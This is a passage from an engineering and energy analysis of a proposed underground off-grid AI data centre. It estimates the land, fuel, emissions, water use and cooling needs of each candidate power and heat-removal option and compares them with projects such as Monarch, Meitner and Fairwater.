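This is very little energy, though the batteries and their electronics must be able to deliver 300 MW at once. With the right electronics, the batteries can also set the frequency and restart the site after a complete shutdown. NLR's *Could a New Kind of Data Center Give Back to the Grid* describes a data centre design from Verrus in which large batteries take over from the grid without interrupting service. Enough equipment can therefore replace the grid's stabilising role, but finding the energy is much harder.

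### The candidate sources

The figures below are rough estimates from typical plants, because Renaissance has no published power design. Land area is per megawatt of steady output and excludes spare units. The dates assume an order in 2027, and the last column covers only the power plant's own emissions.

| Source | Land (acres per MW) | Likely first power | CO₂ for 1,200 MW (million tonnes a year) |
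|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 0.02–0.05 | 2030s | 3.6 |
| Gas engines | 0.01–0.03 | 2028–29 | 4.7 |
| Fuel cells on natural gas | 0.02–0.05 | 2028–29 | 3.2–4.0 |
| Fuel cells on hydrogen | 0.02–0.05, plus storage | No bulk fuel supply in Virginia | 0 |
| Small reactors | 0.03–0.1 | Mid-2030s | 0 |
| Deep geothermal | About 1 | After 2030, doubtful in Virginia | Close to 0 |
| Solar with batteries | 24 | About 2030, if land is available | 0 |

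### Gas turbines and engines

The most efficient gas plants are combined-cycle plants. Burning gas spins one turbine, and the hot exhaust then boils water to drive another with steam. A good plant of this kind uses about 6,400 British thermal units (Btu) of gas for each kilowatt-hour, which means that it turns a little over half of the fuel's energy into electricity. The reference site would use

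1,200,000 kW × 24 h × 6,400 Btu/kWh ≈ 184 billion Btu a day.

A cubic foot of natural gas holds about 1,037 Btu, so the plant would burn about 180 million cubic feet a day. Burning a million Btu of gas releases 53 kg of carbon dioxide (CO₂), so the plant would emit about 3.6 million tonnes a year, as much as nearly 800,000 typical American cars. It would also add more than 1,000 MW of waste heat to the heat the site already has to remove.

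Hester reports that lead times for large, heavy-duty turbines extend into the 2030s, so many developers have turned to smaller machines. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) describes one order for 16 Baker Hughes turbines that together provide up to 270 MW for data centres in Wyoming and Texas. The reference site would need 71 turbines of that size, not counting spares.

Engines are the other quick option. They work like a car engine, burning gas in cylinders to push pistons that turn a generator. According to Cleanview, Monarch's previous owner ordered 2,000 MW of them in January 2026, for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027. The full order would therefore arrive within nineteen months, much sooner than equipment with a wait into the next decade.

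The drawback is efficiency. An engine of this size uses around 8,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, so the reference site would burn about 240 million cubic feet of gas a day and emit 4.7 million tonnes of CO₂ a year. Actual emissions could be higher. Measured AI's *Microsoft's Monarch Option* gives a maximum of 11 million tons of CO₂-equivalent a year for Monarch's 2,160 MW plant, which scales to about 6 million tons at 1,200 MW. That figure includes other greenhouse gases, and part of the difference is probably methane that passes through the engines unburnt. Permit calculations also tend to assume the worst case.

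Gas plants also emit pollutants that affect people nearby. According to *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers* (Meadows, 2026), a preliminary state review found that Monarch's engines could release 619 short tons of hazardous air pollutants a year, including 299 of formaldehyde. Scaled to 1,200 MW, that is about 340 short tons, including 166 of formaldehyde. Meadows reasonably objects to judging a plant by its potential emissions before it has run, but a data centre uses much of its generators' capacity. If Monarch's 1,350 MW of computing ran at full load with a PUE of 1.2, it would use three quarters of the plant's capacity all year.

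Different equipment would change the mix of pollutants, but the plant would still emit them. For Adams Fork, another off-grid data centre power plant, the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (2025) proposed to allow less than one ton of hazardous pollutants a year, but also 194 tons of nitrogen oxides, 206 tons of carbon monoxide and 188 tons of fine particles. Catalysts and filters can greatly reduce such emissions but cannot eliminate them.

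A gas plant would also take up space that the data centre could use. If each of the 530 engines took up 100 square metres, including room for access, the fleet would cover 13 of the site's 30 acres. Putting the engines underground would save surface land but require large shafts for intake air and exhaust. A 1,200 MW combined-cycle plant draws in roughly two tonnes of air every second. Either way, stacks above ground would spoil some of the hidden appearance that the company is selling.

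Interstate gas pipelines already cross Northern Virginia, but a data centre needs a guaranteed share of their capacity and a branch line to the site. The 180 million cubic feet of gas needed each day would take up 9% of the capacity of the Mountain Valley Pipeline, a major line from West Virginia into southern Virginia. A site near gas fields can still need a new pipeline. Hope Gas plans a 30-mile one to supply Monarch, which is near two of the country's most productive gas fields. State officials were reviewing pipeline permits for the campus in June, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *WV DEP Reviews Gas Pipe Permits for Data Center in Mason County* (2026).

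An owner could try to capture the CO₂ from the exhaust and store it underground. Capturing 90% would still leave about 360,000 tonnes a year from the most efficient plant, and rather more in practice because the capture equipment uses energy. The owner would also need a separate pipeline for the CO₂ and suitable rock to store it in. Nscale (2026) says it is pursuing storage to offset Monarch's emissions, but the plant would still need a gas supply and exhaust stacks.

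### Fuel cells on gas or hydrogen

In Bloom Energy's fuel cells, a thin ceramic layer separates fuel from air at several hundred degrees. Charged oxygen atoms pass through the ceramic and react with the fuel, releasing electrons that travel round an outside circuit as electric current. There is no flame, so the cell produces hardly any nitrogen oxides. It is also much quieter than an engine.

The CO₂ remains, because the overall reaction with methane, the main part of natural gas, is the same as in a fire:

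CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O.

Sixteen tonnes of methane yield 44 tonnes of CO₂ whether the gas is burned or used in a fuel cell, so a fuel cell can reduce emissions only by getting more electricity out of each tonne of gas. Current models emit roughly 310 to 380 kg of CO₂ per megawatt-hour, about the same as a good combined-cycle plant. For the reference site, that amounts to 3.2 to 4.0 million tonnes a year. The company's objection to the gas infrastructure that fuel cells need applies equally to turbines and engines.

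Fuel cells are still attractive to a developer who needs power quickly. They come in small units, so a site needs fewer spares, and a factory can ship them without waiting for a large turbine. But Project Jupiter in New Mexico has ordered up to 2,450 MW of them, twice what the reference site would need, and a developer in Virginia would have to wait behind that order.

If the cells run on pure hydrogen, the only thing that leaves them is water. One kilogram of hydrogen holds 33.3 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a cell turns about half of that into electricity. The reference site would need

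28,800,000 kWh ÷ 16.7 kWh/kg ≈ 1,700 tonnes of hydrogen a day,

or about 630,000 tonnes a year. The whole of the United States makes around 10 million tonnes a year, nearly all of it from natural gas and mostly for refineries and fertiliser plants.

Whether the hydrogen is clean depends on how it is made. Making it from natural gas without capturing the carbon releases 9 to 10 tonnes of CO₂ per tonne of hydrogen, which would be about 6 million tonnes a year. The air at the site would be clean, but total emissions would be higher than if the site burned the gas itself. Splitting water with renewable electricity avoids these emissions but takes about 52 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen, so supplying 1,200 MW to the data centre would use about 3,700 MW elsewhere.

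Texas has hydrogen pipelines along its coast and salt formations that can store the gas. Three pipelines meet at ECL's site east of Houston, according to H2Tech's *ECL announces 1-gigawatt off-grid, H2-powered AI factory data center*. Northern Virginia has neither, so a developer there would have to make hydrogen on site, build a long pipeline or truck the gas in.

### Small reactors

A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms to produce heat, which makes steam to drive a turbine. A small modular reactor generates up to about 300 MW and is designed to be built largely in a factory. Four of the largest could power the reference site, with a fifth and perhaps a sixth to cover refuelling and breakdowns. Another option is sixteen 77 MW modules and a few spares.

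Reactors would be easy to supply with fuel, because a year's fuel for 1,200 MW weighs only around 30 tonnes. An efficient gas plant of the same output would use about 3,500 tonnes of gas every day. Reactors emit no CO₂ or smoke while they run, and they are among the few sources that could supply steady power without a pipeline. The owner would have to store spent fuel securely for years, and the plant would need tens of acres of its own.

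The problem with small modular reactors is timing, as none is in commercial operation in the United States. The first in North America, at Darlington in Ontario, should start around 2030, and Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest electricity company, has mentioned the mid-2030s for one in the state. Most projects that pair reactors with data centres are still only plans. In July, DC BLOX (2026) announced that the American government had chosen its consortium to negotiate a lease for an AI data centre with its own generation at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, partly to speed up advanced reactors. Talks over that site, which is federal land with a long nuclear history, are only beginning, so a start-up with no site is unlikely to have a reactor running in Virginia by 2030.

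### Heat from deep rock

An underground data centre might seem well placed to use heat from the ground, but very little heat arrives by itself. The natural flow from the earth's interior is about 65 milliwatts per square metre. Over 30 acres that makes

121,400 m² × 0.065 W/m² ≈ 7,900 watts,

or about 8 kW, as much as five plug-in fan heaters produce. Turning this lukewarm heat into electricity would lose most of it.

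Geothermal plants draw on heat that has built up in rock over a very long time. Operators drill several kilometres down, send water through cracks in the hot rock and use the heat it brings back to drive a turbine. A cubic kilometre of rock releases about 34 terawatt-hours of heat as it cools by 50°C. At an efficiency of 12%, typical of moderately hot wells, that heat would produce about 4 terawatt-hours of electricity. The reference site would have to cool about 2.6 cubic kilometres of rock every year, or nearly 80 over 30 years. If the layer of hot rock were one kilometre thick, the wells would need to reach under nearly 20,000 acres.

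A plant on hotter rock would need a smaller volume of it, because each cubic kilometre holds more heat and the plant converts that heat more efficiently, but hotter rock is harder to reach. Quaise plans a 50 MW plant on very hot rock in central Oregon that could start supplying Google as early as 2030, according to Voltgrid News' *Project Obsidian* (2026). The reference site would need 24 such plants. In Nevada, Google has arranged to get 115 MW from the geothermal company Fervo, according to Power Magazine's *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center*. That is about a tenth of the power the reference site would use.

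Both states have much hotter rock near the surface than Virginia, where the temperature rises by only 20 to 25°C per kilometre in many places. Drillers in Virginia would have to go down about eight kilometres to reach rock at 200°C, so deep geothermal power on this scale would be a research project there. New Mexico looks more promising.

### Solar power with batteries

Solar panels are quick to install and make no pollution as they run. They need a great deal of land, though. Thirty acres can hold about 5 MW of panels, and in Virginia these produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average over the year, once nights, clouds and winter are taken into account. Covering the whole surface of the reference site would therefore provide

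5 MW × 25% = 1.25 MW,

roughly a thousandth of what the site needs. The full 1,200 MW would take 28,800 acres, or 45 square miles, which is about an eighth of Prince William County and nearly 14 times the area of the abandoned Digital Gateway campus.

The site would also need to store 19.2 gigawatt-hours to supply 1,200 MW through the 16 hours of a winter day without useful sunshine. Google's Quantum project in Texas has 640 MW of solar panels and 1.3 gigawatt-hours of batteries, according to Power Magazine. Those batteries could run the reference site for about 65 minutes.

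Bad weather is harder to cover than night. Three overcast days at a fifth of normal output would leave a gap of about 69 gigawatt-hours, and the batteries would recharge slowly afterwards because winter days are short. An owner could cover the gap with extra batteries and panels that would stand idle for most of the year, or with gas generators that would run for a few hundred hours a year. For this reason, nearly every developer who combines solar power with a large data centre has some form of backup.

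In New Mexico, where the sun is stronger, the panels might average 30% of their rated output. That would reduce the land needed to 24,000 acres, and land there is much cheaper. Wind can also help because it often blows at night, but it is weak inland in Northern Virginia. Even in good conditions, the power would have to come over a private line from an area far larger than the data centre's own site.

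### What other developers have chosen

Plans for off-grid data centres have multiplied since 2024, mainly because a grid connection can take years. Most of the largest rely on gas.

| Project | Load | Source of power | Land (acres) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch, West Virginia | 1,350 MW of computing | 864 gas engines and batteries | Up to 2,250 | Early construction in September 2026 |
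| Meitner, Texas | 840 MW in 2025 filings | Wind, solar, batteries and gas | No figure | Construction announced June 2026; has a grid link |
| ECL, near Houston | 1,000 MW planned | Hydrogen | Over 600 | First 50 MW was due in summer 2025 |
| Data City, Texas | 5,000 MW planned | Wind, solar, batteries and gas, later hydrogen | No figure | First 300 MW was due in 2026 |

Monarch, in West Virginia, is the nearest match to Renaissance in size and location, and The Renaissance System includes that state in its list. Ross describes three H-shaped data centre buildings, each with four power nodes of 72 generators, for a total of 864 engines and 2,160 MW. Another 120 engines, most of them diesel, would handle emergencies and other jobs. Nscale has a letter of intent with Microsoft for 1,350 MW of computing, so the plant's generating capacity would be 1.6 times its computing load. At the same ratio,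 a Renaissance site would need 1,600 MW of generating capacity.

*Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon* (Jenkins, 2026) reported in September that crews were still preparing the ground and would soon start on the buildings. Nscale expects to deliver the computers in stages from late 2027 and to have 2,000 MW of generation by mid-2028. Earlier estimates of the opening date ranged from January 2027 to early 2028, according to Cleanview. The state's review was still preliminary at the start of December 2026.

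Nscale hopes to expand the campus to 8,000 MW of generation on up to 2,250 acres, or about 3.6 MW per acre. That is close to the density of the conventional data centres in Atlanta and Childress and about a ninth of Renaissance's target. Developers of rural campuses have little reason to save land, so a tighter layout may be possible, but there is no precedent for one at this scale.

According to Cleanview, Monarch's first developer announced it in 2023 as a 1,000 MW data centre that would run on hydrogen, but it was relaunched in January 2026 as an 8,000 MW gas scheme with no mention of hydrogen. H2Tech's *Energy Abundance announces behind-the-meter data center hub* (2025) reports that Data City in Texas planned to start on natural gas and move gradually to hydrogen from its own salt storage, which would hold 2 terawatt-hours. If that is the energy in the hydrogen, it could run the reference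 site for about 35 days.

ECL has gone furthest with hydrogen. When it announced the Houston project in 2024, it already had a small off-grid data centre in full production, according to H2Tech. The first stage near Houston was to provide 50 MW for about $450 million, with the rest following as customers arrived. ECL's small site is good evidence that hydrogen can run a data centre cleanly, but weaker evidence that it can do so at 1,000 MW, where the difficulty is obtaining enough hydrogen rather than operating the fuel cells.

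Google's Meitner project in the Texas Panhandle comes closest to clean power at the scale of Renaissance, but it is not off-grid. Its Google-owned developer, Intersect (2026), says that more than 1,000 MW of wind, solar and batteries will supply most of the site's electricity from the first day, and on-site gas will supply a smaller share. New Project Media's *Intersect Power pursuing 840 MW data center conversion* describes 2025 filings for a data centre load of 840 MW and a 14-mile power line to sell surplus electricity to the Texas grid.

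The gas plant will have 278 MW of main engines and 49 MW of backup, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Meitner Energy Center*. On a calm night these could cover at most 39% of an 840 MW load. The rest would have to come from batteries or the grid, unless Google turned down some of the computers. Google has not disclosed the final load, so the shortfall may be smaller. Google has far more money and experience than The Renaissance System, and its site is in one of the best places in the country for wind and sun, yet it has kept both gas engines and a grid link.

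The preference for gas is even clearer elsewhere. Oracle and OpenAI planned to run a data centre in Shackelford County, Texas, on hundreds of gas generators, according to ConstructionOwners' *Oracle and OpenAI to Power New Texas Data Center Off the Grid* (2025). Pacifico Energy says it has permission for 7,650 MW of gas generation on a single ranch in Pecos County, alongside batteries and solar panels, as Hester reports. The developer Pure DC has also turned to on-site gas generation in Dublin, where data centres have struggled for years to get grid connections.

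### Which sources fit the company's claims

Salivio reports that the company promises no air pollution and complains about long-term gas infrastructure. Gas turbines and engines conflict with both statements. Fuel cells running on natural gas conflict with the complaint, and also with the promise if CO₂ counts as pollution. The company may mean only the smoke and fumes that harm people nearby. Gas fuel cells would then come close to meeting the promise, but the company criticises that technology.

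Nuclear reactors, geothermal wells, solar panels and hydrogen made with renewable electricity are all compatible with both statements, but none looks able to supply 1,200 MW in Virginia by the time a first full-size site might open. The company hopes to sign agreements in early 2027, and digging the pit alone could take two years, so an opening before about 2030 seems very unlikely. Reactors would probably come too late, and Virginia lacks the right rock for geothermal power. Hydrogen would need a supply network that the state does not have. Solar panels could be ready in time, but only if the developer found 45 square miles of land and an enormous set of batteries.

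The company may have an answer it has not made public. For example, it could be counting on a power plant outside the 30 acres, connected to the site by a private line. The project would then use "no grid electricity", but the plant would still affect its neighbours, and the 30-acre figure would leave out most of the land the project used.

A much smaller first site, drawing 10 MW in total, could run on about 240 acres of solar panels with batteries and some backup, or on 14 tonnes of hydrogen a day, which four road tankers could deliver. A demonstration on that scale could meet all the company's claims about power. At 1,200 MW, the same hydrogen supply would take about 430 tankers a day, or one every three and a half minutes.

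## Removing the heat without municipal water

Nearly all of the reference site's 1,200 MW turns into heat, whatever generates it. A computer chip moves nothing and stores almost no energy, so the electricity it uses becomes heat. The pumps, fans and transformers around it also turn their electricity into heat. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) cites estimates that around 90% becomes waste heat inside the data centre. Nearly all of the rest must also end up as heat somewhere, apart from a trace of light in optical fibres. The site therefore has to get rid of 1,200 MW of heat day and night. Salivio does not report how Renaissance would do this.

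### From the chip to the open air

In a dense AI rack, a metal block called a cold plate sits on each chip, and liquid flowing through fine channels in the block picks up the heat. The liquid runs in a closed loop to a heat exchanger, where the heat passes through thin metal walls into a second loop of water, which carries it to the surface. Fans blow air over the parts of the rack that have no cold plate, and coils transfer the heat from this air to the second loop.

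Halloran, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Impact of Reservoir Thermal Energy Storage for Data Center Cooling*, modelled such a system for a 1,000 MW load in northern Virginia. Their coolant reaches the racks at 40°C and leaves at 50°C. The water in the outer loop warms from 35°C to 45°C, and has to lose those 10 degrees outside before it comes back. The flow it needs follows from

*Q* = *ṁc*Δ*T*,

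where *Q* is the heat to remove each second, *ṁ* is the mass of coolant that flows past each second, *c* is the heat that warms one kilogram by one degree, and Δ*T* is the rise in temperature. For water, *c* is 4,184 joules, so the reference site needs

1,200,000,000 W ÷ (4,184 × 10) ≈ 28,700 kg per second,

or nearly 29 tonnes of water every second. Ten pipes 1.1 metres across could carry it at 3 metres per second, with ten more for the return. Depth makes little difference to the pumps, because in a closed loop the weight of the water coming down balances the water going up.

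The same equation shows why AI racks need liquid cooling. Cooling a 142 kW rack takes about 3.4 litres of water a second, or nearly 8 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 15°C.

If the pumps stopped, the computers would have to shut down almost at once. At full load, 1,000 MW of heat would warm the air in two 4.5-metre-high storeys by nearly a degree a second, if the equipment and walls absorbed none of it. The pumps therefore need backup power as much as the computers do.

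### Why the rock cannot absorb it

An underground building seems to have an obvious place to put its heat. The ground a few tens of metres below Northern Virginia stays at about 13°C all year, and a cubic metre of typical rock takes in about 2.2 million joules for each degree that it warms. In a year the reference site gives off 3.8 × 10¹⁶ joules. Warming rock by 10°C with that much heat would take

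3.8 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (2.2 × 10⁶ × 10) ≈ 1.7 billion m³,

or 1.7 cubic kilometres. Under 30 acres, this is a column 14 km deep. Winick, Kitz and Adams (2025), in *Reducing Data Center Peak Cooling Demand and Energy Costs*, use a higher heat capacity of 2.65 million joules, which would shorten the column to about 12 km. The second year's heat would need as much rock again.

The heat would never reach most of that rock anyway, because rock conducts slowly. The site produces 9.9 kW of heat for every square metre of its plot, about ten times what the midday summer sun delivers. Conducting that much heat through rock with a typical conductivity of 2.5 watts per metre per degree would require the temperature to fall by about 4,000°C in each metre.

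With a more realistic difference of 20°C between the halls and the ground, the floor and walls of a 15-metre box would lose about 1.4 MW on average in the first year, roughly a thousandth of the heat. The loss would then shrink, because heat would have to cross a thickening layer of warm rock to reach cool rock. The warmth spreads about 6 metres in a year but only about 30 metres in thirty years, because the distance grows with the square root of time.

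Small vaults are different because their wall area is large relative to the heat their equipment produces. A bunker with 5,000 square metres of rock surface could lose about 50 kW to the rock in its first year at the same temperature difference, enough to cool ten 5 kW racks. The idea that underground data centres cool themselves probably comes from sites like this, and it is nearly true for a few older, low-power racks.

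### Cold water from fjords, mines and the sea

The larger underground sites use water to remove their heat. Lefdal, the converted mine in Norway, passes its heat to cold water from the neighbouring fjord, and its operator has advertised a PUE of 1.15 or less. At Boyers, Iron Mountain uses a lake inside the mine for cooling.

A lake in a mine can absorb only a limited amount of heat. If no heat escaped, 1 MW would warm a million cubic metres of water by 10°C in sixteen months, and the reference site would do so in less than ten hours. Lefdal's advantage is the fjord outside, which constantly exchanges water with the sea.

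Seawater cooling works even better. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's experimental Project Natick, a sealed capsule on the seabed at a depth of 11 metres, used only 3% of its power for cooling. The developer of an undersea data centre off Shanghai, with a planned capacity of 24 MW, aims for a PUE of 1.15 or less.

Cooling the reference site in Northern Virginia with water from the Potomac would take 29 cubic metres a second if the water warmed by 10°C. That is about a tenth of the river's average flow, and returning the warmed water would raise the temperature of the whole river by nearly 1°C. In a severe drought, the site could need most of the flow of the river, which also supplies Washington's drinking water.

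Groundwater is available in more places, and a site can put it back after use. NGWA's *New research points to groundwater as tool for cooling data centers* (July 2026) summarised a study by University of Illinois researchers. In the system they propose, pumps bring up groundwater, a heat exchanger warms it, and other wells return it underground for later use. The water need not be drinkable, so salty aquifers and flooded mines would work.

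The difficulty for Renaissance is the amount of water it needs. Supplying the reference site's 29 tonnes a second would take about 450 wells pumping 1,000 US gallons a minute each, plus a similar number to return the water. Wells in the fractured rock of the Culpeper Basin often yield far less than 1,000 gallons a minute.

Data Center Frontier's *Wyoming Hyperscale* describes a data centre designed to use an aquifer in this way, with an expected PUE of 1.08 and no water consumption. The data centre had a contract for 120 MW of power, a tenth of the reference site's demand, and its heat was to warm a large greenhouse on the way to the aquifer. Greenhouses and homes can use waste heat in winter, but the operator still needs another way to remove it in summer.

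### Eleven acres of fans

That leaves the atmosphere, which is where nearly all large data centres send their heat in the end. A kilogram of air takes up about 1,005 joules per degree, so with a rise of 15°C the reference site needs

1,200,000,000 ÷ (1,005 × 15) ≈ 80,000 kg per second.

At a density of 1.2 kg per cubic metre, this is about 66,000 cubic metres of air a second. If the air moves at 3 metres per second, the intake openings must total 22,000 square metres, or about 5.5 acres, and more openings are needed to let the hot air out.

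Dry coolers remove the heat at Fairwater, Microsoft's AI data centre in Wisconsin. They work like car radiators, with fans drawing outside air across finned coils full of warm water. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* reports that the site uses 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* gives the site's capacity as 337.6 MW. At the same ratio of fans to capacity, the reference site would need about 610 fans. Each would move about 109 cubic metres of air a second, which is realistic for a fan of that size.

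The fans cannot all stand in one block, because those in the middle would get no air. If they stood in rows two fans wide, on legs 6 metres high, with 12-metre gaps for fresh air to come down, the rows and gaps would cover about 11 acres. That would fit on the 30-acre plot, even on top of the buried building. But people nearby would see five or six rows of machinery, each nearly 350 metres long and taller than a bungalow, instead of the field they might have expected.

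The developer could hide the fans in pits, at some cost in performance. Hot air that cannot get away drifts back into the intakes, and coolers in a pit are especially prone to this. If a fraction *r* of the incoming air is recycled exhaust, the intake temperature rises by

*r*Δ*T* ÷ (1 − *r*).

With a 15°C rise across the coils, recycling a tenth of the air adds 1.7°C at the intake, and recycling a quarter adds 5°C. Tall exhaust stacks would help, but they would be visible. Wide openings may also be weak points in an attack.

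Fan noise is another obstacle to the quieter site the company promises. Three metres of soil would silence the servers and indoor pumps, but the coolers must be in the open air. Sound levels add logarithmically, so 610 identical fans are 28 decibels louder than one. If one fan measured 50 decibels at 30 metres, the whole bank would produce roughly 58 decibels at 300 metres all night, about as loud as a conversation.

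Running the fans at half speed would make each about 15 decibels quieter but halve its airflow, so the site would need twice as many. Together they would produce about 46 decibels at 300 metres, but the rows would take up more of the lawn, about 17 acres in total. The developer Verrus also promises quieter equipment and closed-loop cooling, but both of its proposed sites still face fierce local opposition, according to *How to build a more flexible, quieter, less obnoxious data center* (Roberts, 2026).

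### Eleven million gallons a day

Evaporating water allows a site to use smaller coolers and less electricity. A kilogram of water absorbs about 2.45 million joules as it turns to vapour, nearly sixty times as much as it absorbs when it warms by 10°C. If evaporation carried away all the heat, the reference site would lose

1,200,000,000 ÷ 2,450,000 ≈ 490 kg per second,

which comes to 42 million litres, or about 11 million US gallons, a day. Evaporation leaves salts behind, so operators also have to drain off some of the concentrated water and replace it. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, allow the salts to reach nine times their original concentration, which means draining one litre for every eight that evaporate. At the reference site, this would produce about 1.4 million gallons of salty waste water a day. It would have to go to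 a sewer or a treatment plant, or the company would break its promise of no water pollution.

In practice, some heat warms the air directly, so water consumption varies with the weather. The usual measure is water usage effectiveness, the litres of water consumed for each kilowatt-hour of computing. Zhang and colleagues simulated liquid-cooled systems in 57 cities and found values from 0.38 to 2.63. At those rates, 1,000 MW of computing would consume 2.4 to 17 million gallons a day.

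Rain could supply very little of the water. Northern Virginia gets a little over a metre of rain a year. If the site caught all the rain that fell on its 30 acres, it would collect about 130,000 cubic metres a year, or an average of 95,000 gallons a day, which is less than 1% of the 11 million gallons needed.

Rainwater would be more useful as a reserve for heatwaves. Spraying a fine mist into the intake air to cool it by 5°C would use about 590 cubic metres an hour, so a year's rain could do this for about 220 hours. Storing the full amount would require a very large tank, equal in volume to more than a metre of water over the entire plot. Microsoft's rainwater systems are much smaller. According to Priest and Solomon's *Inside Microsoft’s two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth*, the company's new data centres in Quebec should collect up to 1.5 million litres a year,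 less than an hour's supply for the reference site.

Private wells would technically meet the promise to use no municipal water. But Salivio also reports an aim to end dependence on "community" water resources, and neighbours' wells draw on the same groundwater. If 250 mm of rain reaches the water table each year, the site would use all the rain that reaches it across about 15,000 acres, about 500 times the site's own area.

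Recycled sewage is a better source, and data centres already use it. Priest and Solomon report that recycled, reused or other non-potable water makes up 74% of Microsoft's supply in Quincy, Washington, 79% in San Antonio and 99% in Singapore. At 70 gallons per person, about 160,000 people produce 11 million gallons of waste water a day. In most places a public utility would treat and deliver it, so the site would still depend on the community for water, though not for drinking water.

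### Water from fuel

A site that generates its own electricity from hydrogen or natural gas also produces water. Fuel cells would use 1,700 tonnes of hydrogen a day and produce about 15,500 tonnes of water, or 4 million gallons. An efficient gas plant would produce about 2 million gallons a day, nearly all of it as vapour in the exhaust.

At least one company is already marketing such a system. Energy Concepts' *New System Enables Data Centers to Operate Without Utility Power* (2026), an August press release, announced a 5 MW module that runs on natural gas, captures most of its carbon dioxide and produces about 12,000 gallons of water a day. A generator of that size with 40% efficiency would put nearly 13,000 gallons of water a day into its exhaust, so the claim is chemically possible, but the module would have to recover almost all of that water. The 240 modules needed for 1,200 MW would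 supply 2.9 million gallons a day, about a quarter of what full evaporation would use.

To collect the water, the plant has to condense the vapour, and each kilogram that condenses gives off about as much heat as it will remove when it evaporates again. Over a full day, recovered water therefore adds almost no cooling. It is still useful because the plant can condense it on a cool night and evaporate it on a hot afternoon. It can also supply toilets, cleaning and fire tanks, which need much less water than cooling does.

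### Filling the pipes once

The simplest way to avoid using municipal water is to cool without evaporation. A sealed loop with dry coolers recirculates the same water for years. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a loop whose first fill equals the yearly water use of 20 homes, and which should run for at least six years unless the water's chemistry deteriorates. At 300 gallons per home per day, that is about 2.2 million gallons. Four times that amount would take only about 1,100 road tankers, compared with 210,000 truckloads of earth from the pit.

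The company's claim about municipal water is therefore believable, but its design doesn't need to be underground to achieve this. Colossus 2 already uses air-cooled equipment at close to 1,000 MW. Part of Fairwater, however, relies mainly on outside air and uses additional water in the hottest conditions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says new AI data centers use as little water annually*.

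A dry system needs extra electricity on hot days. A dry cooler cannot cool water below the air temperature, and in practice the water stays several degrees warmer. Halloran and colleagues assume a gap of 5°C, so the air must be no warmer than 30°C for the cooler to return water at 35°C. Air temperatures in Northern Virginia exceed 30°C for a few hundred hours in a typical year. During those hours the site needs chillers, large refrigerators that pump heat from the water into a hotter fluid so that the dry coolers can still release it.

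A chiller's coefficient of performance is the heat it moves divided by the electricity it uses. In 15 years of Virginia weather, Halloran and colleagues found a worst value of 6.38. For 1,000 MW of heat, that means

1,000 ÷ 6.38 ≈ 157 MW of electricity.

Other assumptions give higher peaks. *Project Phase 1 Report* (2026), a study of dry cooling in Loudoun County, Virginia, and Maricopa County, Arizona, estimates that cooling a 1,000 MW load takes 10 MW in cold weather and up to 300 MW in hot summer hours. Arizona's desert heat probably explains part of the difference. In a Texas example, Winick and colleagues assume a coefficient of performance of 2 at 38°C, which would mean 500 MW for the same load.

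The reference site has 200 MW for everything except computing. That is enough for Halloran's 157 MW and about 20 MW of electrical losses, so a PUE of 1.2 is a sensible allowance for a hot hour in Virginia. A 300 MW peak would exceed it, and an off-grid owner would have to buy more generators. Gas turbines also produce less power when the air is hot, which is when the peak would occur.

Warmer coolant would reduce the peak. Zhang and colleagues calculate that dry coolers could work without chillers for at least 99.5% of the year in every climate zone if racks accepted water at 49°C. They note that Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware can take water at up to 45°C. With the same temperature gaps as in Halloran's model, water at 45°C would let the site run without chillers until the air reached 35°C, so it would need them for a few dozen hours a year at most.

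But warmer chips leak more current. From measurements on a server at three coolant temperatures, Zhang and colleagues estimate that its power use rises by about 0.28% per degree. Going from 40°C to 45°C would therefore add about 14 MW at the reference site. An operator would do best to allow warmer water only on hot afternoons, when switching off the chillers is well worth the extra 14 MW.

A low PUE can hide this effect, because PUE counts the extra power as computing. Over a whole year, however, the dry systems in the study have a median PUE of 1.075, slightly better than the 1.083 for evaporative ones. Spray pumps use power whenever they run, and a dry cooler's fans barely have to turn in cool weather.

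| Site or study | Where the heat goes | PUE | Water (litres per kWh) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefdal, Norway | Fjord | 1.15 or less | No figure | Operator's claim |
| Undersea centre, Shanghai | Sea | 1.15 or less | No figure | Design target |
| Wyoming Hyperscale | Aquifer and greenhouse | 1.08 | 0 | Design target |
| Tampa, Florida | Air, from a warm-water loop | 1.25 | 0 | Simulation |
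| Zhang and colleagues, dry | Air | 1.07–1.19 | 0 | Simulation |
| Zhang and colleagues, evaporative | Air and vapour | 1.07–1.18 | 0.38–2.63 | Simulation |
| Microsoft's own data centres, 2025 | Mostly air | No figure | 0.27 | Company average |

The Tampa result comes from *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026), which compares a warm-water loop with an air-cooled design whose PUE was 1.43. Tampa is hotter than Northern Virginia for most of the year, so a PUE of 1.25 there is encouraging. Zhang and colleagues assume highly efficient power equipment, so a new operator may not match their very low figures. Microsoft's average covers both old and new buildings. Microsoft also acknowledged in *Sustainable by design* (2024) that replacing evaporation with mechanical cooling increases PUE.

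### Storing cold underground

Rock could absorb a data centre's heat for an afternoon, although it is a poor place to put heat for thirty years. The operator would cool a body of rock when the air is cold, then send heat into it during the hottest hours, while the chillers stay off. Cooling the rock again in the next cool spell would keep the heat from building up. Winick and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. One pumps water through a deep layer of porous rock full of salty water. The other circulates fluid through sealed pipes in boreholes, so the heat has to conduct through the surrounding rock.

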